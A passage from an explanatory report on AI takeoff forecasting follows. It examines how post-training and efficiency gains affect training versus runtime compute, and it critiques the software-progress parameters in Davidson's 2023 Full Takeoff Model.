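| 2 years | 3.2× | 3.8 months |
| 5 years | 1.6× | 5.5 months |

The reasoning-model estimate doesn't determine which row applies. Forethought's adjustment for post-training shortens a doubling time of eight or nine months to six, which is equivalent to growth from post-training of about 1.4× to 1.6× a year. Davidson and colleagues left the yearly rate to future work and suggested tracking how the gain from the best available enhancements rises over time.

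The best available set of enhancements improves performance less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the figures for chain of thought, the verifier and step-by-step feedback gives nearly 1,900, but those figures come from different models and benchmarks, and all three enhancements address the same weakness in mathematical reasoning. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually well below the product, though few of the papers they found report results for enhancements both separately and together.

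AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is a partial exception. Its developers added six techniques in sequence to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Together, the six techniques were worth about six times the training compute. In Minerva's results, the interaction between techniques depended heavily on the test. Adding majority voting to the fine-tuned model raised the estimated compute gain from 5 to 6 times on school mathematics, but from 67 to 2,400 times on university science problems.

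Some gains can also happen only once. Majority voting is an obvious idea, and there may not be a much better way to choose between finished answers. A prompt to reason step by step should add little to a model that already does so by default. Other gains come from distillation and don't improve frontier models. One example is the roughly tenfold gain of Microsoft's Orca, a small model that learned from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

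Larger models often benefit more from an enhancement, so the gain measured on a small model may be lower than the gain on a frontier model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured this under controlled conditions.

 

This 2026 study pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, varying the compute at each stage. The improvement from additional reinforcement learning grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same tendency on mathematics. Reinforcement learning is therefore not equivalent to multiplying training compute by a fixed factor.

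Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute because a single figure for it applies only at a particular scale.

The remaining difficulty is the cost of running the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord uses OpenAI benchmark data to find that matching the benefit of 100 times as much runtime compute for a reasoning model typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started out spending very little on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining. A 10,000-fold increase from there would cost $10 billion at constant prices, and a second would cost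 $100 trillion.

Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will require models to write many more tokens per answer. If he is right, a modeller who projects the early gains forward as a yearly improvement in software is partly counting growth in runtime compute as software progress. Ho and Berg were more optimistic in 2025. They expected high returns for at least another year, partly because the method was new and easy improvements probably remained.

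### Counting the same gain twice

Adding a post-training gain makes sense if the starting rate covers pretraining alone, as the eight-month figure does. Rates based on the benchmark scores of finished models already include much of that gain. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, anything that raises a model's scores without raising its training compute counts as better software, whether it is better pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or longer thinking. Every model that advanced the study's capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the study's estimate of 6× a year includes the effect of reasoning.

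Suppose that pretraining efficiency grows 3× a year and post-training adds another 2×. The efficiency of finished models then grows 6× a year, doubling every 4.6 months. A modeller who takes the 6× from benchmark scores and multiplies it by 2 for post-training counts post-training twice, and gets growth of 12× a year and a doubling time of 3.3 months.

Some enhancements fall outside the benchmark rate. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised agent scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. But they kept the best score when a model had results under several settings, and some of their outside data came from tests that used their own scaffolds. A modeller could therefore add only the benefit of scaffolding beyond what those tests already used, and nobody has separated out that benefit in these data.

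Speed-ups in the benchmark record can also lead to double counting. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Someone who uses the faster trend as a baseline and then adds a bonus for reasoning counts reasoning twice. The timing matches only loosely, however, since Ho and colleagues found a similar break several months before reasoning models appeared. Their detection method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that contained no break.

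A takeoff model can also count part of the benefit of reinforcement learning twice. When reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, almost all of its benefit counted as better software. As developers use more compute for it, part of the benefit comes from the additional physical compute. If the modeller's figure for training compute already includes this addition, a compute-equivalent gain measured against pretraining alone counts its contribution again.

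In principle, dividing the rate for finished models (6× a year) by the rate for pretraining (2.8×) gives the contribution of post-training, about 2.1× a year. But the two studies cover different years and tests, and the range around the 6× runs from 1× to 50×. At 1×, the same division would imply that post-training had made models worse.

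## What an efficiency gain does to training compute and to runtime compute

In a feedback loop where AIs do AI research, efficiency gains can provide either a more capable model, if training takes less compute, or more copies, if running the model takes less compute. The rates of 2.8× and 6× a year apply only to training compute, so they don't show how far runtime compute has fallen.

Davidson separates the two effects in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the text behind Open Philanthropy's 2023 model. He distinguishes between tasks AI can perform and tasks it could fully automate. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the available chips could run only one copy, people would still do nearly all the work.

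At present, running a model takes little compute compared with training it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published a few months before its simulation paper, estimates that a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model can then use those chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

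### Training and running costs from model size

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token to run. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. This pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Training on D tokens therefore takes

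training compute ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

With a fixed training budget, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this trade-off in 2022 and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the result. They used the same formula for prediction error as Ho and colleagues, without the terms for time:

L = E + A/N^m + B/D^n

At the best split of the budget, 1% more parameters and 1% more data must reduce the error equally. Otherwise the developer could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. This gives the condition mA/N^m = nB/D^n. If m and n are about equal, the best ratio of D to N is the same at every scale, and both grow with the square root of training compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give exponents of about 0.5 for both. The usual rule of thumb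 is 20 tokens per parameter, though some later checks put the ratio closer to 25. Substituting D = 20N gives

training compute ≈ 120N²

running cost per token ≈ 2N ≈ √(training compute / 30)

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.9 × 10^23 operations for training and 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token for running the model. A model with 100 times the training compute would need only ten times as much compute per token to run.

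The same arithmetic reproduces Forethought's number of copies. Dividing 6ND by 2N shows that the compute for a training run could instead process 3D tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same compute could process about 47 trillion. If the run took three months, the typical duration for a leading model in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, and each copy processed ten words (about 13 tokens) a second, the chips could run about 450,000 copies, assuming they worked as efficiently as in training.

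### How much of a fourfold training gain reaches running costs

Suppose new software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of four. Forethought argues that the compute needed to run a model with that capability then falls by a factor of between two and four.

The 2× applies if the software achieves the same performance with a smaller model. A model half the size needs half the operations per token and, under the Chinchilla rule, half as many training tokens, so training compute falls fourfold and runtime compute halves. In general, a model that is Z times smaller takes Z² times less compute to train and Z times less to run. The 4× applies if the improvement reduces training and runtime compute by the same factor, for example through a design that needs a quarter of the operations per token and the same amount of data.

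But the saving in runtime compute can be smaller than 2×. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the training compute needed for a fixed prediction error falls at the rate u + v, where u is the software gain in effective model size and v is the gain in effective data. Runtime compute falls only at the rate u. If all the progress comes from better data, the developer reaches the old capability with a quarter of the tokens and a model of the same size, which takes as much compute to run as before.

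| How the software cuts training compute fourfold | Running cost at the old capability | Running cost of the better model from a full training budget |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the parameters, the same data | one quarter | one half |
| Half the parameters, half the data | one half | unchanged |
| The same parameters, a quarter of the data | unchanged | doubled |

The last column shows what happens if the developer uses the gain to train a better model. The developer then trains with its full compute budget, which is four times what the old capability now requires. Four times the training compute means twice the parameters, so each entry in the last column is double the one beside it. The better model may take less compute to run than its predecessor or twice as much, depending on where the training gain came from.

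So if training efficiency doubles every 8 months, runtime efficiency could double every 8 months (if the gain comes entirely from u), every 16 months (if half comes from u) or never (if it comes entirely from v). Measurements of training compute alone can't distinguish between these cases.

The most direct comparison comes from image recognition. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run a system at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. The compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. These similar rates support the 4× end of the range, at least for image systems of that decade.

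Forethought expects the training and runtime efficiency of language models to grow at roughly similar rates, because some improvements favour training and others favour running. These improvements may not balance, and Forethought's main figure for running costs is a price trend, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. If most recent progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, a smaller share of the training gain would directly reduce the compute needed to run a model.

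A developer can also use a training gain to finish a training run sooner. In one version of its simulation, Forethought assumes that training runs must halve in length each time the pace of software progress doubles. On its rough central estimate, software would have to double five times for the pace to double if training runs stayed the same length. Halving their length requires one more doubling, for a total of six. This matches the estimate in Forethought's retraining paper that acceleration takes about 20% longer.

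### Improvements sorted by the cost they change

Some improvements affect only one kind of compute, and a few reduce one at the expense of the other.

| Improvement | Training compute for a given capability | Runtime compute for a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner data, or a better method of adjusting parameters | falls | little direct change |
| Mixture of experts | falls | falls |
| Fine-tuning that adds no running cost | falls | falls, by less |
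| Distillation | no saving at the frontier, which has no better teacher | falls |
| Pruning and quantisation | roughly unchanged | falls |
| Caching, or sending easy tasks to a smaller model | unchanged | falls |
| Training a small model for longer than the rule suggests | rises | falls |
| Long reasoning or repeated attempts | falls | rises |

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network. The parameters used for a token, called active parameters, determine the compute for both training and running the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the efficiency gain from using a mixture of experts at about 2×, with the caveat that newer versions of the technique may do better.

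Pruning removes parameters from a finished model, and quantisation stores parameters with fewer digits. Caching keeps earlier results for reuse, which helps agents that read the same text repeatedly. Forethought adds such techniques separately because estimates of training efficiency miss them. With these techniques included, a fourfold gain in training efficiency could come with a total saving in runtime compute of more than 4×.

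Post-training enhancements often resemble the half-and-half case. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they reviewed did not change the compute needed to run the model. If such an enhancement is worth four times the training compute, the developer can match the old capability with a base model trained on a quarter of the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model has half the parameters and takes half as much compute to run.

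Long reasoning is different because it uses more runtime compute in place of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined several techniques that trade one kind of compute for the other, including pruning and chain-of-thought reasoning. They estimated that 10 to 100 times as much runtime compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute.

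MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a more recent example from the science test GPQA Diamond. One model used 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300. The first model used 14 times as many tokens, but the difference in runtime compute is probably smaller. If both models followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller one would use about a third as much compute per token, and so about 4.5 times as much runtime compute in total.

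In a takeoff model, long reasoning has the drawback that each AI doing research uses more chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that developers who rely on long reasoning can run fewer copies of each new model at once.

### How far current models depart from the rule

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but this ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Researchers call training beyond this ratio overtraining.

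Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives how a developer should split compute between training a model and running it. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of runtime compute, the developer reaches a given performance with the least total compute by using a fraction α/(α + β) of it for training. When a tenfold increase in training compute cuts runtime compute tenfold, the split should be equal. When half an order of magnitude of extra training compute saves a full order of magnitude of runtime compute, two thirds should go to training.

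The error formula shows how the exchange rate worsens. Assume for illustration that m and n are both 0.3, and hold the error fixed:

| Model size, relative to the optimum | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| 1/4 | 11× | 2.8× |
| 1/8 | about 800× | about 100× |

Halving runtime compute by overtraining a smaller model takes only 20% more training compute. Reducing it to an eighth takes a hundred times more, and a model below about a tenth of the original size can't match the original's performance with any amount of data. Overtraining can therefore reduce runtime compute with little extra training compute at first, but further reductions soon require better software.

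Many open models are well past the first halving. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, which covers releases up to July 2025. The last column compares each model with one trained on 20 tokens per parameter using the same training compute.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Running cost per token, relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
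| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 214 | 214 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 39 | 39 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 22 | 400 | 22% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 438 | 438 | 21% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 16 | 484 | 20% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. They look heavily overtrained if one counts only active parameters, but close to the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter if one counts all of them. The best ratio for such models need not be 20 on either count, so their low runtime compute is firmer evidence than the label "overtrained". Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish parameter and token counts.

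Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters grew 3.1× a year from 2022 to August 2025, by which time recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter. If developers kept the ratio at 400, running cost would still grow with the square root of training compute, and the conversion from 4× to between 2× and 4× would still hold. The square-root relationship fails if the ratio keeps rising. For example, if a developer's training compute grows 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and its ratio grows 3.1× a year, its models become only 1.3× more expensive per token each year, compared with 2.2× at a constant ratio.

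The same trend can be mistaken for software progress. In the illustration with exponents of 0.3, a model with 20 times the optimal ratio costs about a third as much to run as the optimal model of equal capability, but takes nearly twice the training compute. The ratio grows 3.1× a year, so it rises twentyfold in about two years and eight months. Overtraining alone would then lower running costs by about 1.6× a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attribute 3× a year to algorithmic progress, and dividing out the effect of overtraining would leave about 1.9×. This correction is probably too large, because part of the rise in the ratio comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts designs, which are a real improvement in software.

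Running a model many times on the same problem could raise the ratio further. Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same runtime budget, equal to one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts within that budget. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and extrapolated to training runs of 10^25 operations, where they found that the best models would be much smaller and more overtrained than under the Chinchilla rule. They then trained models of this kind, which beat compute-optimal ones for the same runtime budget. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so an AI researcher gains that much only if it can recognise which of its attempts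 succeeded.

### When one software level can multiply both kinds of compute

Open Philanthropy is justified in using a single software level S for both training and runtime compute if the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability has fallen by the same factor as the compute needed to train it. The developer then gets both a better model and more copies of it. This doesn't count any gain twice, because the software saves operations in both training and running the model.

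If the compute needed to run an AI has fallen by less than the compute needed to train it, using a single efficiency level for both overstates the number of copies that can run. Forethought warns that a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to get a faster model or a more powerful one, but a modeller can't count the whole gain towards both.

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of its current model. New software then halves both the parameters and the data that a given capability requires, which cuts training compute to a quarter.

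| Use or calculation | Capability of the model | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the old capability | as before | 200,000 |
| The developer trains a better model with its full budget | as if from 4× the training compute | 100,000 |
| A modeller sets S = 4 for both kinds of compute | as if from 4× the training compute | 200,000 |
| A modeller does the same but forgets that the better model is larger | as if from 4× the training compute | 400,000 |

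Only the outcomes in the top two rows are possible. If the modeller sets S = 4 for both training and runtime compute, they multiply runtime compute by four, then divide by two because a model of the higher capability would have had twice the parameters under the old software. This gives 200,000 copies of the better model, twice the true number. That figure would be correct if the software had instead cut the parameters to a quarter and left the data unchanged.

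Takeoff models can fix this by tracking a separate software level for runtime compute. If training efficiency rises by a factor G, runtime efficiency at fixed capability rises by G^φ, where φ = u/(u + v). Forethought's range of 2× to 4× corresponds to φ between ½ and 1. A fixed stock of chips can then run G^(φ − ½) times as many copies of the best model. For a 10,000-fold training gain, this gives 100 times as many copies if φ is 1 and no increase if φ is ½, so a modest error over one year becomes large over a long simulated takeoff.

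Gains from long reasoning fail the test by a wider margin. Suppose a reasoning method improves a model as much as ten times the training compute would, but makes it write ten times as many tokens per task. The same chips can then do a tenth as many tasks at once. A modeller who enters the method as S = 10 for both kinds of compute would predict 3.2 times as many tasks, which is too high by a factor of about 32.

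## The Full Takeoff Model of 2023

Open Philanthropy's Full Takeoff Model applies a single software level to both training and runtime compute. Tom Davidson, who designed the model, took the growth rate of that level from one measurement of image-recognition systems, divided it by an estimate of research growth, and halved the result. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains the framework. Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where readers can enter their own parameters. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website.

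### Compute in units of 2020 algorithms

Davidson extended Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute would have been enough to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson turned that baseline into a unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run in *2020-FLOP* is the number of operations that a developer would have needed to train an equally capable system with 2020 algorithms:

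2020-FLOP = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × 2020-FLOP per FLOP

The last factor is the software level S, which equals 1 in 2020. A run of 10^26 operations at S = 5 therefore counts as 5 × 10^26 2020-FLOP.

Davidson's central guess is that training an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks (AGI, in his usage) would take 10^36 2020-FLOP, and that training one able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32. These thresholds stay fixed while S rises, and every kind of algorithmic progress enters the model as a rise in S. This only makes sense if some amount of compute would have been enough to train such AIs in 2020. Davidson assumes this, provided the experts of 2020 had two to five years to experiment with the extra compute. The unit cannot represent an advance that no amount of compute could replace.

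He writes that the ideal data would be trustworthy estimates of the compute needed to train AGI at different dates. Since nobody has these, he uses the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a benchmark. But the unit measures a gain in frontier capability, expressed as the extra compute old software would need to match today's best system, while the benchmark data show how the compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time.

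Davidson expects investment to accelerate after "wake-up", when companies and other important actors recognise what AI could be worth. Spending on the largest training run then grows at about 97% a year, FLOP per dollar at about 23% and software at 31%. Together these make 2020-FLOP grow at 151% a year, or roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude, with software supplying a fifth of the growth. Most of the growth in spending comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run, which can't continue for long. Once it ends, spending grows at only 22% a year and software supplies a larger share of the growth.

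### From a 16-month halving to r = 1.25

The 31% figure started as an estimate that training efficiency grew 52% a year. That estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much training compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Hernandez and Brown mostly used existing open-source versions of the newer designs and trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the set and the number of passes through it. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which Forethought cites as OpenAI's finding. This is a halving every 16 months, equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 52% a year in training efficiency.

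The result depends somewhat on training choices. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Had its developers stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, which over the same period means a halving time of about 18 months. They also smoothed the schedule for gradually shrinking the adjustments made to a network during training. This often raised the measured efficiency of a newer design two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

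For the research input, Davidson took growth of 20% a year in spending on computer-vision researchers. As on any steady path, returns to research are the ratio of the two growth rates:

r = 52% / 20% ≈ 2.5

He then halved this. Cotra had argued that researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would be less efficient at cutting the cost of something nobody has done before, such as training a transformative model. She replaced the 16-month halving time with two to three years, and the midpoint of 2.5 years gives 28% a year. Davidson made what he calls an equivalent adjustment to r:

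r = 2.5 / 2 = 1.25

In his notation, r is 1/β, and λ, the penalty for parallel work, is a separate parameter. He says a λ below 1 would not change his conclusion, because the historical data determine the product of r and λ. His value of 1.25 is therefore comparable to λ/β in the other models.

To get from r to a forecast, Davidson needed the future growth of research input. He put it at 25% a year after wake-up, higher than his 17% for hardware research, because AI software starts from a smaller base (a guessed $10–20 billion a year, against $70 billion for semiconductors) and was already growing faster. He would be surprised by anything below 15% or above 40%. The forecast is then

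growth of S = 1.25 × 25% ≈ 31% a year

and software doubles every 2.2 years. It doesn't reach this pace at once, because r applies to cumulative input. If annual input switches from 20% to 25% growth, cumulative input grows at about 23% four years later, and software at 29%.

In his simulations, Davidson let r vary from 0.8 to 5. If research input grows at 20% a year, software doubles every 4.3 years at the low end of that range and every 8 months at the high end. The range is wide, but the same method gives unstable answers even for hardware, where the data are much better and figures on research spending and chip performance go back to 1970. Davidson gets a hardware r of 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018.

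### Counting researchers by their papers

The 20% comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who used the number of paper authors in three fields of machine learning as a proxy for the number of researchers. He multiplied the number of authors from each country by the average salary of scientists there, and Davidson then adjusted the totals for inflation. Between 2012 and 2020, the adjusted totals grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (data in the form of networks).

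Davidson suspects that the true growth was lower, mainly because the figures look very high to him. A count of distinct authors may not track the number of full-time researchers. The salary weights are meant to adjust for quality, but they are the same for everyone in a country, and he expects most newcomers to be young. He also notes that the model requires the growth of cumulative input, which was slower than the growth of annual input if the fields grew more slowly before 2012.

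This all points to a higher r. For example, if input to computer vision really grew at 15%, the ratio would be 3.5 before it is halved and 1.7 after. The other two fields point to a lower r. The table divides three rates of software growth by each of Besiroglu's input rates. The last row uses the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for language-model pretraining.

| Software growth per year | Vision input, 20% | Language input, 36% | Graph input, 42% |
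|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 52% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet halved, 26% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Language pretraining, 104% | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Only two of these pairings compare progress and research in the same field: ImageNet with vision research, which gives 2.6, and pretraining with language research, which gives 2.9. Davidson was right to use vision for both progress and research. He concedes that he would probably have chosen a lower r if he had started from the 42%. But the halved rate is a guess about general AI, so there is no obvious reason to keep dividing it by the growth of vision research, the slowest-growing of the three fields.

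These problems affect the 31% forecast less than they affect r, because an error in measuring past research input cancels out if projected input contains the same proportional error. Suppose research input, properly measured, grew at 40% instead of 20%. Then r falls to 0.63. If input growth is still expected to rise by a quarter after wake-up, from 40% to 50%, the forecast is 0.63 × 50%, which is 31% again.

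It stops cancelling when AI does the research, because the outcome then depends on whether r itself is above 1. At the halved software rate, r drops to 1 if research input grew at 26% a year, and input grew faster than that in two of Besiroglu's three fields. So the central value of 1.25 is only weak evidence that r for software is above 1, and Davidson's range includes values on both sides.

To set the model's starting number of researchers, Davidson multiplied the world's population by the share of world output spent on AI software research, about 0.02%, and got 1.6 million people for 2022. He says this is 10 to 100 times too high, because these researchers earn far more than the average worker. The error doesn't affect r, which depends only on growth rates. He thinks it also has little effect on the simulations, because the compute needed to train a capable enough AI nearly always limits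 automation more than the compute needed to run it.

### The halving and the record of language models

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calls his 2.5-year doubling time for software conservative and writes that most measurements in specific domains show doubling every one to two years. Elsewhere in the summary, when estimating how soon superintelligence would follow AGI, he writes that software is already doubling roughly once a year.

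His second argument for the discount was that progress towards AGI might resemble the average over all areas of AI, while people may mostly measure the areas that move fast. But he also noted that some advances might save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, in which case the compute needed for AGI could be falling faster than the compute needed to match AlexNet.

Language models have since become the main route to general AI, and their training efficiency has grown faster than the discounted rate. Cotra expected about half the ImageNet rate, but an eight-month halving time is twice that rate. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, S grows by a factor of about 5 with a 2.5-year doubling time, 23 with a 16-month doubling time and 512 with an eight-month doubling time.

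Some of this evidence predates the model. Hernandez and Brown reported that the training compute for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They thought the ImageNet trend likely underestimated progress in the most ambitious systems of the time. Davidson cites their results for other tasks and says people had told him of faster recent progress in language models. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he credits Epoch AI with an estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for the previous decade, or a doubling about every nine months, and warns that progress towards AGI might differ. In the same slides, the model's median software doubling time ten years before full automation is 2.9 years, almost four times as long.

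Part of Cotra's argument still holds despite this evidence. Predicting the next word gives researchers feedback at least as fast as ImageNet does, so a rapid fall in the compute it requires doesn't show how fast the compute required for an unprecedented system falls. Hernandez and Brown, however, thought that unprecedented systems were a reason to expect a *higher* rate. Studies of this type measure progress only after somebody first achieves a capability, so they miss the earlier advances that made it feasible. Their example is DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Since 2020-FLOP is based on exactly this kind of comparison with older methods, their argument is more relevant to Davidson's S than to most uses of the ImageNet trend.

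The case for a low rate looks better if gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains of 1.3× a year for very small training runs, which roughly matches the halved figure. Their estimate for 2023 training budgets is 2.1× a year, though they extrapolated it from small experiments. That is a continuous growth rate of 74%, nearly three times the halved figure. The larger runs are the relevant ones for a model whose thresholds start at 10^32 2020-FLOP, and Davidson had named the possibility that gains depend on scale as a reason against his own adjustment.

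On balance, 2.5 years was too slow a doubling time for language models. Davidson's r of 1.25 may not have been too low, though, because research input has also grown faster than his 20%. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew 86% a year. Dividing the 104% for pretraining by 86% gives 1.2, close to Davidson's 1.25. The two rates come from different periods, so the match doesn't confirm his value, but it shows how r could be about right even if both rates used to calculate it were far too low.

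### One software level for training and running

In Davidson's model, better software lets AI perform more of the research tasks and lets more copies work on each automated task. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified formula for the resulting research input:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the compute that runs AI researchers, measured in 2020-FLOP, and f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Research input equals L with no automation and C with full automation. Its growth rate is (1 − f) × the growth rate of L + f × the growth rate of C. For example, if half the tasks are automated while L grows at 25% a year and C at 100%, research input grows at 62.5%. At r = 1.25, software growth then rises towards 78% a year as the growth rate of cumulative input approaches 62.5%. S is one of the factors in C, so faster software growth raises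 research input further.

The full model adds bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do. It also reserves a fixed share of software research for physical compute, which represents experiments. Davidson measures this compute in ordinary FLOP, so better algorithms don't increase it. But his r is based on counts of authors, which don't include compute, so r doesn't account for it.

The model accounts for more capable systems usually being larger. AGI takes 10,000 times as much training compute as AI that can do a fifth of tasks, but Davidson's central guess is that it takes only 100 times as much compute to run (10^17 2020-FLOP per second, compared with 10^15). This difference in scaling follows the Chinchilla rule. S then reduces the physical compute for both by the same factor.

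One of Davidson's illustrations depends on that last step. He supposes that a developer trains AGI with 10^32 2020-FLOP in four months, or about 10^25 per second. The developer then uses a tenth of the same chips to run AI researchers that each need 10^16 2020-FLOP per second, which gives about 100 million of them. But the chips perform ordinary FLOP. If S is 100, they perform 10^23 FLOP per second, and a tenth of them can run 100 million copies only if the compute needed to run each copy has also fallen 100-fold since 2020. If it has fallen tenfold, that tenth can run 10 million.

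Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that training and runtime efficiency could grow at different rates. He says he is concerned with runtime compute when AIs do the research, and that he won't distinguish the two unless it matters. The footnote ends with an unfilled placeholder for how the Full Takeoff Model handles the difference.

At the low end of Forethought's range for language models, runtime efficiency grows half as fast as training efficiency. An r of 1.25 for training would then be only 0.63 for the number of copies, which is below the threshold, so more copies alone would not make software progress accelerate. The developer would still gain from training better models, but Davidson's simple condition for a software-driven acceleration counts only the amount of AI labour.

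The *Takeoff speeds report* wrongly describes the 52% as the fall in *runtime* compute for a fixed performance. Runtime compute would be the right quantity for this purpose, but the 44-fold saving and the 16-month halving time refer to training compute. Hernandez and Brown chose to measure training compute because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them.

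The mistake makes little difference to r. Hernandez and Brown did what they call a shallow check of runtime compute, and found that the amount needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months. For ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, it halved every 13 months. These halving times correspond to rates of 55% and 64% a year, which would put r at 2.8 or 3.2 before it is halved. They caution that they have many fewer data points for runtime compute.

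Using a single S for both training and runtime compute roughly assumes that one system can deliver both savings, but similar rates in two separate records don't show that. EfficientNet-b0, the classifier with the 44-fold training saving, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Operations per image in training are roughly proportional to operations per image in use, so EfficientNet-b0 needed about half as much compute to run as AlexNet. The 18-fold runtime saving behind the 15-month figure came from a different network, ShuffleNet. A developer in 2019 could not have gotten both savings from the same network.

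OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a 2020 post about the same study, presents gains in runtime efficiency as important mostly for their economic implications, and less for any effect on future research. That priority no longer holds once AI systems do the research, as they do in Davidson's model.

### The rerun with newer data

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters who published the rapid AI progress scenario AI 2027, discusses a later run of the model. It reports that the model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings. Compute and algorithms have both progressed faster than he expected, and the newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

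The rerun gives one result for the two changes together, so it doesn't provide a corrected value of r. Davidson estimated that using 2.5 instead of 1.25 for r would bring AGI forward by about three years, but the median moved by roughly a decade, which suggests that r alone can't account for the shift. Faster growth in physical compute probably explains much of the rest. A higher starting rate of software growth would also contribute, and it doesn't require a higher r. Research input growing at 40% a year with r at 1.25 produces the same 50% software growth as input growing at 20% with r at 2.5.

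## Models that count money or compute as the research input

Davidson measured research input by counting paper authors and weighting them by salary. Other modellers count dollars spent on software research, or compute used for experiments. The same record of efficiency gains gives a different r for each input. The choice also affects what a model predicts once AI does the research, because better software multiplies AI labour but not chips.

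### Software research as something money buys

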